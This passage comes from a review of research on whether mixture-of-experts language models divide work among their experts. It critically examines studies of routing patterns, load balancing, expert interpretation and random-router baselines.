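Wang, Xu and colleagues argued in January 2026 that the same few experts dominate whatever the subject. They ran OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine domains. For each domain and layer, they listed the experts with the highest average routing weight, taking as many as the model runs per token. The mean Jaccard overlap between domains was about 0.87 in all three models. Two lists of eight that differ in one expert have an overlap of 0.78, so a typical pair of domains differed by one expert or none. The Gini coefficient of the routing weights was 0.90 for OLMoE, 0.92 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.95 for Qwen3.

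The recurring experts are called a "standing committee". To qualify, an expert must be on the list in more than 80% of domains, and no other candidate may have a rank that is both better on average and steadier. The committees have between one and five members. In one DeepSeek-V2-Lite layer, four experts hold 70.5% of the routing weight, while in several OLMoE layers the committee is a single expert holding about 15%. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has committees even though its two shared experts already process every token.

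The main doubt is that, by default, they read the routing only at the last token, as described in the previous section. If the questions all end with the same formatting, the overlap might be high only because one formatting token goes to the same experts in nine contexts.

The Gini coefficients strengthen this doubt. If every question sent its last token to the same $k$ of $E$ experts with equal weights, the coefficient would be exactly $1 - k/E$, which is 0.875 for OLMoE, 0.906 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.938 for Qwen3. The reported values are all within about 0.02 of these. The ratio of $k$ to $E$ therefore already accounts for the higher value in Qwen3, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a sign that a larger pool of experts amplifies the dominance of a few. They also report that OLMoE layers typically use between 12% and 20% of their experts, and 12.5% is eight experts, the number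 each token is sent to. Load balancing during training makes such narrow use unlikely over ordinary text, but it would be much less surprising if the recorded tokens were nearly all alike.

A supplementary analysis used 1,000 passages of web text in ten languages from the C4 corpus. The passages have no common question format, but the analysis still found committees of one to four experts that received between 12% and 66% of the routing weight, so small dominant groups can appear without a template. However, the analysis covered only DeepSeek-V2-Lite and compared groups of languages, so it cannot show whether the model uses the same experts for law and biology.

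The C4 and MMLU committees also had mostly different members. Wang and colleagues list 28 committee members across 14 layers for C4. Only 8 of them also belong to the MMLU committee for the same layer, with no more than one in any layer. Chance would produce about one match, so some experts do recur, but a committee that changes this much with the dataset is not very permanent. Membership also changed with the number of experts that OLMoE selects. Only 39% of the original members remained when it selected six experts instead of eight, and only 17% when it selected four.

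Wang and colleagues studied what the committees do by looking at which words they process. In several domains, the router repeatedly sent words such as "what" and "suppose", question marks, and common words such as "the" and "in" to committee members. It spread chemical symbols and financial jargon over many experts. They conclude that the committee controls reasoning and grammar while other experts supply knowledge. But the same pattern would appear if the router just sent frequent words to fixed experts, and the word lists can't be used to tell whether the committee controls reasoning or only processes question words.

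### What happened when the committee was removed

Wang and colleagues then blocked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time, shared its routing weight among the remaining experts, and reran MMLU. The share of correct answers fell from 0.39 to 0.12, 0.09 and 0.03 when they blocked it in the shallow, middle and deep layers that they present as representative. Across all eleven layers they tested, the share ranged from 0.03 to 0.19. The share of questions with no answer rose from 0.03 to between 0.33 and 0.38.

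They acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with blocking random experts or other experts that the model uses equally often. Without that comparison, the fall may only show that a trained model performs badly when it loses any heavily used expert.

Two details suggest that the loss of an important group doesn't fully explain the results. In the deepest layer tested, the model answered 62% of the questions but got only about 5% of those answers right, whereas guessing among four options would get 25% right. A model that had lost its knowledge but could still choose a letter should have scored higher, so the masking may have disrupted the form of the answers.

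The damage also depended little on the committee's share of the weight. Blocking the four experts that held 70.5% of the weight in layer 19 left accuracy at 0.07. Blocking the committee in layer 21, a single expert with 22% of the weight, left it at 0.05. The test is good evidence that the model is sensitive to this kind of masking, but weak evidence that the committee has a special role.

### Languages diverge at the ends of the network, subjects in the middle

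Studies of multilingual text avoid the last-token problem by using whole passages. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) averaged the routing weights over all tokens in each passage. They decided against using only the last token because routing varies strongly with a token's part of speech, type and position. Their passages were translations of the same texts, so the subject stayed constant while the language changed.

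In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE and gpt-oss-20b, routing for other languages differed most from routing for English in the early and late layers, and least in the middle. Phi-3.5-MoE was an exception in its first two layers. OLMoE, which was trained mainly on English, showed this pattern clearly only for languages it handles fairly well, such as French and Chinese. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3-30B-A3B with a different dataset. They also found that related languages, such as Russian and Ukrainian, used more similar experts than unrelated ones.

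In the middle layers, models route a language more like English if they score higher on reading comprehension in it. The correlation between routing divergence from English and reading comprehension was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE, but only between −0.40 and −0.60 in gpt-oss-20b. Bambara, in which all the models score very poorly, kept a high divergence throughout. Shared experts in the middle layers may help a model apply what it learned in English to other languages. Poor comprehension could also cause the divergence, by producing hidden states that the router cannot match to those for English.

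Bandarkar and colleagues compared English texts on mathematics and medicine with general English text. Routing differed most in the middle layers, the opposite of the pattern for language. The effect of subject was weaker than that of language, but it contradicts the idea that subject makes almost no difference to routing. Part of the effect may come from format, because the mathematics and medicine texts were instructions and exercises, while the general texts were ordinary passages.

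Bandarkar and colleagues also listed the experts whose selection rate rose by more than 30 percentage points for a subject, and those whose rate rose by as much for a language other than English. None of the four models had an expert on both lists. They regard this as a clean separation of language from task. But the threshold is strict, so many experts could respond to both a language and a subject without reaching it.

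Chen and colleagues tested language specialisation with the kind of control the committee study lacked. They masked the experts used far more for one language than for the others, then measured mathematical accuracy in that language and in the others. The table gives averages over eight languages. Without masking, average accuracy was 84.5%.

| Layers masked | Accuracy when a language loses its own experts | Accuracy when another language's experts are masked |
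|---|---|---|
| Early | 73.1% | 83.3% |
| Middle | 83.6% | 84.2% |
| Late | 78.4% | 84.2% |

The contrast between the columns shows that these experts matter mainly to the language that uses them. Most of the effect comes from Swahili and Bengali, which have little training data. With early masking, accuracy fell from 54.8% to 6.8% in Swahili and from 84.8% to 53.6% in Bengali, but hardly changed in English. Late masking also made the model mix languages in its answers. The small effect in the middle layers is harder to interpret because they contain fewer experts that belong mainly to one language, so the experiment removed less there.

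Bandarkar and colleagues raised the scores of experts that a model uses for mathematics in English, and average accuracy on mathematics in other languages rose by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points in three models. The gain appeared only when they changed the middle layers, and they had to tune the settings separately for each model.

### Narrow tasks

Herbst and colleagues looked for specialisation in something much narrower than a subject or a language. In April 2026 they argued that an expert typically performs one narrow task, such as completing a chemical name or continuing a phrase after "and".

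Each expert calculates intermediate numbers, called neurons, before it produces its output. Herbst and colleagues used sparse probing to test how many of these neurons they needed to recognise a concept. For each of 58 concepts from grammar, mathematical typesetting, program code and ordinary text, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept. They selected the $k$ neurons whose average activity differed most between examples and non-examples, and trained a simple classifier on those neurons alone. If one neuron is enough, that neuron responds mainly to the concept, whereas if the classifier needs dozens, the network spreads the concept over many neurons that also respond to other things.

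One study tested 12 models, some mixture-of-experts (MoE) and some dense. Probes using a single neuron often reached nearly their best score on experts but did much worse on dense networks. OLMoE, with about 1 billion active parameters, did better than a related dense model with 7 billion. MoE models that run a smaller fraction of their experts had cleaner neurons, and Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts, had the least clean neurons of the MoE models.

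The design of the comparison favours MoE models. Herbst and colleagues report the best layer of a dense network but the best expert in any layer of an MoE model, and OLMoE has 1,024 experts to choose from. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent it. An average OLMoE expert would receive about 625 of the 5,000 tokens, and the highest of a thousand scores from small samples tends to be too high. The filtering can also change the mix of examples: if an expert receives almost only tokens that show the concept, a classifier that always answers "yes" will score well. The reported gap is large, but some of it probably comes from the router and the selection procedure rather than the neurons.

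Next, they had a language model describe whole experts. For each expert, they gave the model 20 passages in which the expert's contribution was highest, along with the tokens the expert promoted there. A second language model then used the description to try to separate ten passages in which the expert was active from ten in which it was not. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that were correct with the share of active passages that were found.

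The descriptions include some very specific tasks. A Qwen3 expert responds to the administrative geography of Iran and promotes place names. An OLMoE expert completes the rules of role-playing games, for instance by following "DR" with "Damage Reduction". Others are more like subject specialists, such as an OLMoE expert for patents and legal documents.

Finally, Herbst and colleagues tested whether experts affect the output as their descriptions predict. They chose 30 OLMoE experts at random from three layers and generated 20 sentences for each from its description. Every sentence had a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word that it should promote. In "the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". They ranked all 64 experts in the layer by how much each one's output directly raised the target word's score. In most cases, the chosen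 expert ranked first or at least in the top eight.

A place in the top eight is weak evidence, because OLMoE runs only eight experts on each token and the other 56 contribute nothing. Any expert that runs and raises the target's score at all will therefore be in the top eight. First place is much stronger evidence. The control was also weak. On sentences written for other experts, the chosen expert did not run in 80% of cases, but an average OLMoE expert does not run on 87.5% of tokens. The experiment shows that the descriptions predict when an expert will run. It does not show that the model needs the expert to produce the target word, because Herbst and colleagues calculated contributions without removing the expert.

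They also cite the specialisation scores described in the previous section. In late layers, scores based on 5,000 fine clusters of tokens were far higher than scores based on 10 broad ones, and they conclude that these experts perform precise tasks rather than cover broad subjects. But dividing categories into smaller ones cannot lower this kind of score. The 5,000 clusters are not exact subdivisions of the 10, but the same tendency applies. It is more informative that, in late layers, scores for the tokens that experts promote rose more sharply than scores for the tokens they receive. Late experts may therefore differ more in their outputs than in their inputs.

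### Several unrelated jobs in one expert

Lasy and colleagues agree that routing follows fine distinctions but deny that each expert has only one function. Language contains far more fine categories than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle many of them. Lasy and colleagues argue that the categories sharing an expert are mostly unlike one another. One expert in their study responds both to a type of instruction in the C programming language and to herbs and spices.

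Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the categories. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical construction. The dictionary for gpt-oss-20b had 131,072 features. For each expert, they estimated how much removing each feature would affect whether the router selected that expert, and kept the 20 most influential features.

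They then had a language model describe each feature and sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert had a single subject, its 20 features should all fall into one group, whereas 20 features drawn at random would fall into 16.6 groups on average. In the deepest layer they tested in each model, an expert's features averaged 11.3 groups for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE.

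This is strong evidence against an expert for each subject, but it also shows that an expert's features are more alike than a random set. A score of one is a very strict requirement, because a broad subject such as medicine could easily cover several of the 50 groups. The selection procedure may have raised the scores a little. Each feature could belong to only one expert, so if two experts specialised in medicine, one would have lost some medical features and received less typical ones.

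A network may combine unrelated jobs in one expert because features that rarely occur together can share it without interfering with each other, while related features would often need it at the same time. Lasy and colleagues also suspect that load balancing contributes by forcing the router to divide similar tokens among many experts.

If experts have several jobs, a description that lists them all should predict routing better than one that names a single job. Lasy and colleagues had a language model write such descriptions from 45 features per expert. The model was given examples where the feature was present and the router selected the expert, and examples where the router did not select it. A second language model then used each description to judge which of 100 passages involved the expert, when 15 of them did. The table gives the average F1 scores.

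| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Description by the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Description from 45 features | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The new feature descriptions improved on the token lists by about 65% for gpt-oss-20b. Two abstracts of *RouterInterp* on the conference's website put the improvement at 57% and 77%, so the exact figure depends on the version. Always answering "yes" would score 0.26 in this test, so the token lists were barely useful for this model. The feature descriptions are clearly better but still far from complete. When the language model used one to predict that an expert was involved, it was wrong slightly more than half the time.

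The low scores for Herbst and colleagues' method are compatible with the scores above 0.8 that they reported, because the two tests differed. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative passages, so always answering "yes" would score 0.67, and they took the positive passages from the expert's strongest activations. Lasy and colleagues used any passage that contained a token routed to the expert, and required a closer match in context. On OLMoE, 19% of the descriptions made by Herbst and colleagues' method scored exactly zero in this second test because they were too narrow. A description of an expert's strongest activations can evidently be accurate and still leave out much of what the expert processes.

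A result from another model suggests that experts' outputs do differ in kind. Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, trained small dictionaries to reconstruct the outputs of the 128 experts in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B. The dictionaries explained 51.8% of the variation in the outputs when each expert had its own, and 38.7% when the same number of dictionaries were assigned to experts at random for each passage. Some of this gain comes from the architecture, because each expert can write to at most a quarter of the dimensions of the hidden state, and knowing which expert ran reveals which quarter. Bistras and Johnson did not measure how much of the gain this explains, or test whether people can interpret the dictionary entries.

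### Paths through several layers

If a single expert has several jobs, the combination of experts in successive layers might still identify one of them. Ye and colleagues made this argument in April 2026. They begin from the fact that a router multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, and can therefore respond only to certain directions in it. In a layer with 128 experts, there are at most 128 such directions, while the hidden state of Qwen3-30B-A3B has 2,048 dimensions. Any hidden state $h$ can be split exactly into two parts:

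$$h = h^{\text{vis}} + h^{\text{blind}}, \qquad P\,h^{\text{blind}} = 0$$

Here $P$ is the router matrix. The visible part $h^{\text{vis}}$ determines all the scores, so changing the blind part does not affect which experts the router selects in that layer. The selected experts still process the blind part.

In six models, Ye and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a token's language, identity and position from the part of its representation that affects routing (the visible part) and from the part that doesn't (the blind part). This information was mainly in the blind part, especially in the middle layers. They conclude that routing there depends on something more abstract than the surface of the text. But the blind part is much larger, so it would contain more information about almost anything. Comparing the visible part with a random set of directions of the same size would show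 whether routing is really independent of surface features.

The blind part also predicted the top expert in the next layer with 65% to 75% accuracy, compared with about 35% for the visible part. Ye and colleagues infer that each layer uses information that the previous router could not use. If so, successive routers would sort tokens by different criteria, and a token's path through the experts would reflect several distinctions, not just the one reflected by a single expert.

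Their main example is the colon. They plotted 500 paths through Qwen3's 48 layers for colons in three roles: before a data type in program code, before a list or explanation, and between hours and minutes. The three sets of paths are visibly different although the token is the same, so routing cannot depend on token identity alone. This does not prove that the paths follow the colon's function, because the surrounding text also differs greatly between the three roles.

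For a broader test, they grouped tokens from English, Chinese and Spanish text that took the same path through nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with that meaning. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish word for fat and a Chinese term for blood lipids. To find where this structure came from, they also clustered the visible part, the blind part and the full hidden state separately. In all three cases, an automatic scorer rated at least 95% of the groups as meaningful. However, the blind part's groups were mostly repetitions of one word. Ten tokens sampled from one of its groups included only 1.1 different tokens on average, compared with 4.3 for the visible part.

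The visible part therefore groups different words by meaning more than the blind part does. The evidence is less complete for the title's claim that single experts have several meanings while paths have one. Ye and colleagues did not score single experts the same way. Nine conditions also select far fewer tokens than one, and a small group is more likely to be coherent than a large one. A fair comparison would need groups of similar size, for example by dividing the tokens an expert receives into smaller groups with similar hidden states.

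### Which results conflict

Many of the disagreements arise because researchers compare different things. Jiang and colleagues saw no obvious pattern by topic in Mixtral's routing, while Olson and colleagues found that word senses slightly changed it, and both findings can be true. The findings of Lasy and colleagues and of Ye and colleagues are also compatible, since a path can separate the unrelated functions of a single expert. The multilingual studies and Ye and colleagues both found that language has little influence on routing in the middle layers and more in the early and late layers.

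Wang and colleagues and Bandarkar and colleagues disagree about whether the subject of a text affects which experts run, even though both studied OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Averaging over whole passages is the better method for this question, so the evidence favours some specialisation by subject. Its size will remain uncertain until someone compares texts on different subjects in the same format.

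Herbst and colleagues and Lasy and colleagues also disagree about OLMoE, which both studied. One group describes its experts as specialists in narrow tasks, and the other describes them as collections of unrelated tasks. Both could be right if an expert contributes strongly to one task and a little to many others. Researchers could test this by measuring what share of an expert's total output, over all the tokens it processes, falls within its description. "Narrow task" is a reasonable summary if the share is high, but if it is low, the description covers only the expert's most noticeable work.

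Neither outcome would show how many computational modes the model has. An expert that processes both C instructions and spices might apply a different procedure to each, or the same one to both. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens because their content is similar or because they require similar processing.

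## What besides a division of labour can produce a routing pattern?

One expert could receive far more legal text than chance would explain, in every sample tested, even if the network has no separate procedure for processing legal text. The pattern could instead come from the way the network represents legal text, from a training penalty, or from the words that legal documents contain.

### Similar hidden states get similar scores

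A router is a linear function, so hidden states that are close together get scores that are close together. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that this accounts for expert specialisation. Suppose a layer has two experts and two-dimensional hidden states, and the router matrix has the row (1, 0) for expert 1 and (−1, 0) for expert 2. Expert 1's score is then the first number of the hidden state, and expert 2's score is the negative of that number.

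| Token | Hidden state | Score of expert 1 | Score of expert 2 | Expert selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0.1) | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| B | (1.9, 0.3) | 1.9 | −1.9 | 1 |
| C | (2, 5) | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| D | (0.05, 0) | 0.05 | −0.05 | 1 |
| E | (−0.05, 0) | −0.05 | 0.05 | 2 |

Tokens A and B have similar hidden states and therefore similar scores. Token C is far from A but has the same scores, because the two differ only in the second number, which doesn't affect this router. Tokens D and E have almost identical hidden states and scores, but they go to different experts because they fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

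Proposition 1 in the paper states the general rule. Let $\Pi$ be the operation that keeps only the main directions of a sample of hidden states, meaning the few that account for most of their size. For any two tokens $i$ and $j$,

$$\lVert P h_i - P h_j \rVert \le \lVert P\Pi \rVert \, \lVert \Pi(h_i - h_j) \rVert + \lVert P(I-\Pi)(h_i - h_j) \rVert$$

The left side is the distance between the two tokens' scores. The first term on the right is the distance between their hidden states along the main directions, multiplied by the most that the router can stretch such a distance. The second term covers the remaining directions and is small if the main ones capture nearly everything. When the hidden states are close, the right side is small, so the scores must be close too. This is only an upper limit, so distant hidden states may have distant scores or, like A and C, identical ones. Wang and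 colleagues found both cases among pairs of tokens in the middle layers of five models. They also found that whole passages with more similar average hidden states used more similar experts.

The proposition concerns scores, and conclusions about which experts are selected are less certain. In one test, Wang and colleagues kept only 1,200 of the 2,048 directions in each hidden state. The top-scoring expert usually stayed the same, but a lower-ranked expert, such as the sixth, changed for more than 40% of tokens. Many selections near the cut-off are therefore close calls, like the one between D and E. A statistic that counts all selected experts equally includes more of these close calls than one based on the top expert.

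The inequality is compatible with specialisation, since every linear router obeys it, including one that separates law from biology perfectly. But it moves the question from the router to the hidden states, which weakens the inference from routing to computational modes. A dense network also represents law and biology differently. If someone multiplied its hidden states by a random matrix and called the highest-scoring rows "experts", the experts chosen would depend on the subject, even though every token went through the same feed-forward network. As a control, researchers could apply random matrices to a model's real hidden states, compute the specialisation score for each, and attribute to the learned router only the amount by which its score exceeds theirs.

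### How load balancing can hide a division or create one

Hidden states tend to have a large component in common, which is a problem for a router that has to use its experts equally. Wang and colleagues write each hidden state as

$$h_i = \mu + \xi_i$$

where $\mu$ is the same for all tokens and the differences $\xi_i$ average to zero. Suppose that $\mu$ is (5, 0) and the hidden states are (5, 1), (5, −1), (5, 0.5) and (5, −0.5). The router in the table would send all four to expert 1. A router with rows (0, 1) and (0, −1) would send two to each, because $\mu$ now gives both experts the same score and only the differences count.

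Their Proposition 2 shows that balancing pushes a router towards the second kind of solution. It uses a simplified penalty, the squared distance between the experts' average routing probabilities and equal shares:

$$L(P) = \left\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{softmax}(P h_i) - \frac{1}{E}\mathbf{1} \right\rVert^2$$

When scores are small, the softmax is nearly linear. Averaging over tokens then cancels the differences $\xi_i$ and leaves only the effect of $\mu$, so the penalty is near zero only if $P\mu$ is about the same for every expert. The proof covers a router trained for balance alone, and Wang and colleagues expect only a partial effect in real models.

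Their evidence from finished models fits this explanation but is not decisive. In gpt-oss-20b, tokens' hidden states become more alike with depth, but their router scores stop becoming more alike after layer 11, and the router's weights align less with the direction the hidden states share. Trinity Mini and Moonlight, two models balanced without a penalty, show no such suppression of the shared direction. However, their developers also used a different optimiser, and Trinity's hidden states do not become more alike with depth, so its router had less to suppress.

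In *Beyond Magnitude*, Xiros, Damianos and colleagues (2026) designed a router that removes the shared component. It scores each expert by how much better that expert matches the token than it matches a running average of the layer's hidden states. The boundaries between experts then followed linguistic structure significantly more closely than with ordinary routing. Hidden states can evidently be divided more clearly than an ordinary router divides them.

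Which features count as shared depends on which tokens the penalty averages over. In a batch of only legal text, the features of legal text belong to $\mu$, and balancing discourages the router from using them. In a mixed batch they belong to $\xi_i$, and the router can use them freely. Large models train on many devices at once, and each device holds a few sequences that often come from one source. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Demons in the Detail* that most open training software computes the balancing loss separately on each device. If a device holds only program code, its loss pushes the router to spread code over all the experts.

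Qiu and colleagues trained models in which the devices shared their expert counts, so that expert use had to be balanced only across the whole batch. When each device was balanced separately, experts' selection frequencies differed little between code, mathematics and literature, and none exceeded 0.15. With whole-batch balancing, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics, and related domains such as Chinese law and Chinese literature shared many of their most frequently selected experts. Quality also improved, with perplexity in a 3.4-billion-parameter model falling from 8.17 to 8.04 when the balancing scope grew from 4 sequences to 512.

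A larger scope includes more tokens and more varied ones, so Qiu and colleagues tested the effect of variety separately. They computed the loss on only as many tokens as one device holds, but drew them at random from the whole batch. Perplexity was again 8.04, so the gain came from variety. This control measured model quality, so it is only indirect evidence that variety also explains specialisation.

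Falke and colleagues tested specialisation directly, on text with known domains. They trained one-layer models with 32 experts on Wikipedia in eight languages, chosen for their different scripts, and compared 98 balancing set-ups. When the balancing loss covered a single sequence, weakening it made experts purer but their use less even. Computing the loss over a wider scope improved both purity and evenness. The scope mattered more than the choice among four balancing methods. Experts also specialised less when each had a fixed capacity and skipped any tokens above it, because an expert for Thai overflows whenever a device holds a Thai article. In a model 35 times larger, a wider scope again reduced prediction error, most clearly on specialised text such as mathematics, but they did not measure purity there.

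A model may lack visible specialisation by subject because of how its training software balanced the load across experts. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why studies of earlier models found routing patterns for tokens but not for domains. Balancing can also produce a division that the task doesn't need. If commas made up 40% of a text and each of four experts had to take a quarter of the tokens, at least two experts would have to process commas, even if all commas needed the same treatment. To detect either effect, researchers need to compare models that differ only in how they were balanced, because no statistic computed on a finished model can separate the influence of the balancing penalty from that of the task.

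### Who wrote the text, and whether the model is reading or writing

Routing records come from particular texts, and two texts on the same subject can differ in many other ways. Wang and colleagues compared which experts in three MoE models were activated by solutions to 30 competition mathematics questions, written by about 60 reasoning models. Two solutions to the same question by different reasoning models shared only about 60% of their most-used experts (measured by the overlap of top-p sets, with p at 0.8). This overlap was no greater than that between one reasoning model's solutions to different questions, and far smaller than that between its separate attempts at the same question.

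The figure of 60% means little by itself. If a model used its experts evenly, each top-p set would contain 80% of the experts, and two random sets of that size would have an overlap of about 67%. The comparison between conditions is more informative, and it suggests that an author's habits of length, layout and phrasing affect routing about as much as the choice of question does. But all the questions were mathematical, so the test cannot show whether habits matter as much as the difference between mathematics and law. Still, a comparison of subjects should keep both the authors and the format the same.

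A model's routing can also differ between reading a prompt and generating an answer. Wang and colleagues gave the model Ling-mini pairs of prompts that differed in one respect: the concept to explain, the style of the explanation, or the language in which to solve a problem. Expert use was nearly identical within each pair while the model read the prompt. During generation, it stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the prompts did not indicate which pairs would diverge. This is less surprising if the paired prompts shared most of their words, since the answers were free to differ. Still, researchers who want to know how a model routes its answers have to record routing during generation.

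In the deep layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts while the model read them. To test how far this overlap goes, Wang and colleagues deleted experts in up to two of the last layers, keeping only the 12 of 32 that a single handwritten paragraph used most. The model's prediction error on prompts about four different topics rose by less than 10%. The error rose substantially when the texts also included answers, so testing on prompts alone had missed some of what the deleted experts contribute.

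Wang and colleagues suspect that the overlap in late layers comes from the standard format of the model's replies. Late layers prepare the output, and gpt-oss-20b starts its answers to very different requests in much the same way, with a phrase like "We need to". Consistent with this explanation, the overlap shrank when they removed the formatting that marks a text as a chat message, and an instruction-tuned model that doesn't write out its reasoning showed no comparable collapse. The standing committee may have a similar cause.

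Repetition can also change routing. When Wang and colleagues repeated each text up to 12 times, even models that normally routed unrelated texts to different experts began routing them to the same ones. Shuffling or reversing the words of a passage lowered the router's highest probability, so a difference in routing entropy between two domains may only mean that one of them is less like the training text. Shuffled copies of the same passages are an easy control, because they keep the words and remove most of the meaning.

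### The token itself, its frequency and its position

Domains use different words, so a router that responded only to individual words would still route them differently. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by keeping only the token types that occurred in all 18 of their groups of text, which covered nine domains. Only 6 to 11 types remained, making up 9% to 16% of the text. These tokens still activated different neurons inside the experts in different domains, so context has an effect that word choice cannot explain. However, types this widespread are presumably punctuation and very common words, and the result may not hold for the rest of the vocabulary.

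Other studies also found that the token alone does not determine the route. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) compared the routes a Qwen model used to produce the token that marks the end of its answer. Fewer than 5% of the most similar routes came from a different mathematics problem, so the route identified the problem even though the token was always the same. But the surrounding text also differed, as it did for the colons that Ye and colleagues studied, so this is weak evidence for different procedures.

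*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* reports that identical tokens use 86% different experts depending on context. The token still has a considerable influence on routing, because the remaining 14% overlap is far above chance. Each layer has 1,024 experts, so if the router selected a dozen of them at random, two selections would overlap by only about 1%.

How much routing depends on the token and how much on its context changes with depth. In gpt-oss-20b, Wang and colleagues found that "apple" used mostly the same experts in everyday and programming text in the first layer, but fewer of the same experts in later layers. In *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced this change to the parts of the hidden state, which is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all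 earlier layers. Because the router is linear, each expert's score is very nearly a sum of contributions from these parts. A part that adds the same amount to every expert's score cannot affect the selection, so they measured each part's influence by how much its contribution varies across experts.

In OLMoE, the token's initial vector strongly influenced routing in the first two MoE layers, but its influence then fell rapidly. The initial vectors' contributions clustered by part of speech, with words like "the" and "of" in especially tight groups. In most later layers, the outputs of earlier experts had the largest influence. The calculation separates only direct contributions, though, and the token's identity can still affect the route indirectly because those earlier experts processed the same token.

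A token's position affects routing most at the start of a text. Li and colleagues found that the first token produced such unusual scores that they analysed it separately, and first tokens were also the outliers in Wang and colleagues' plots of hidden states against scores. First tokens make up a larger share of a sample of many short texts than of a few long ones, so researchers should exclude them or compare texts of equal length.

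Word frequency clearly affects routing in models that can vary the number of experts per token. *ProbMoE* (2026) reports that its router used more experts for rare tokens than for common ones in a sample of 656,000 tokens. *LD-MoLE* (2025) reports the same tendency for small experts added to an existing model during fine-tuning. Both papers suggest that rare tokens need more processing capacity. Alternatively, the router may separate the experts' scores less sharply for rare tokens because it was trained on fewer examples of them. In either case, a domain with many technical terms would seem to use more experts than ordinary conversation, even if the network processed a rare word the same way in both. Comparing words of equal frequency across the two domains removes this effect.

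### Training history and the numbering of experts

Developers sometimes build an MoE model from a dense one by copying its feed-forward network into every expert and training further. The experts are identical when copied, so if the routing weights sum to one, the layer's output is the same whichever experts run. The router already produces a pattern because it responds to hidden states, but there is no division of labour. Differences between experts appear only through later training, and they may stay small.

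Wang and colleagues think that starting the experts as copies is the likely reason Mixtral's experts show little specialisation, but they mention this only in passing and don't test it. Balancing on each device and Mixtral's small number of experts could have the same result. Separating these explanations would require training one model from copies and another from scratch, with the same data and balancing.

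Early training conditions can also have a lasting effect on routing. Qiu and colleagues trained a model with balancing over 2 sequences, then switched to 512. The final perplexity was 7.38 with the narrow scope throughout, 7.32 when they switched halfway, 7.28 when they switched after a tenth of training, and 7.20 with the wide scope throughout. The early switch recovered only about half of the difference, although the wide scope applied for 90% of the run. Routers tend to settle early, as the saturation measurements in OLMoE also showed, so a routing pattern may partly reflect conditions that no longer applied when training ended.

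The training recipe may matter more than the type of router. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* compares an ordinary linear router with one based on cosine similarity, using the same recipe and three random seeds for each. The experts' tokens scored 0.250 for coherence with the linear router and 0.232 with the cosine router, and 0.361 and 0.362 for distinctness. The paper concludes that the recipe drives specialisation. The type of router made little difference in this comparison, but the results don't show which part of the recipe was responsible.

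Changing only the seed raises a more basic problem, because expert numbers are arbitrary. Swapping experts 3 and 7 in a layer, along with their rows in the router matrix, would not change the function the model computes. Two runs could therefore divide their tokens identically but number every expert differently. If expert 3 handles punctuation in one run and verbs in another, that doesn't show that the runs divide their tokens differently.

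Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, dealt with this by matching each expert in one run with the most similar expert in another run that differed only in the seed. Their small language models had 1,024 very simple experts per layer. The output weights of the best matches were no more similar than chance. This is expected even if the experts do the same jobs, because nothing in training makes the two networks use the same coordinates for their hidden states.

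Comparing the 20 words that each expert promotes most avoids the problem of coordinates. The best matches had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.15 in one design and 0.13 in another, or about five shared words out of 20. Ternovtsii and Bilak describe this as 500 times the chance level, but their chance level of 0.0003 is for a single random pair. With 1,024 candidates and a vocabulary of 32,000, the best random match would usually share one word, for an overlap of about 0.03, and the observed overlap is roughly five times that. Some of the experts' roles seem to recur across seeds, but most of the words on each list do not.

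The words an expert promotes reflect its outputs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the two runs divided their inputs in the same way. Researchers could test this without matching experts between runs by checking whether pairs of tokens that share an expert in one run also tend to share one in the other, across many pairs. A routing pattern that changes completely with the seed may still be useful to its network, but the task cannot require it.

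### Routers that never learn

If a learned division of tokens were essential to an MoE model, replacing the router with an arbitrary one should make the model much worse. Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Towards an Empirical Understanding of MoE Design Choices*, tested this in small language models with four experts per layer, two of them active. They compared a learned router with one frozen at its random starting values and one given new random values at every step. Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026), in *Self-Routing*, ran a similar comparison with eight experts, and Ternovtsii and Bilak tested a fixed random router with their 1,024 small experts. The table gives perplexities, so lower is better.

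| Experts per layer and test text | Learned router | Fixed random router | New random router at each step | Dense network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, Wikipedia in four languages | 9.91 | 9.81 | 11.75 | 10.83 |
| 4, English web text | 22.63 | 22.69 | 26.88 | 24.39 |
| 8, English Wikipedia | 26.7 | 27.0 | 34.6 | 33.6 |
| 1,024, English Wikipedia | 33.93 | 35.03 | – | 34.49 |

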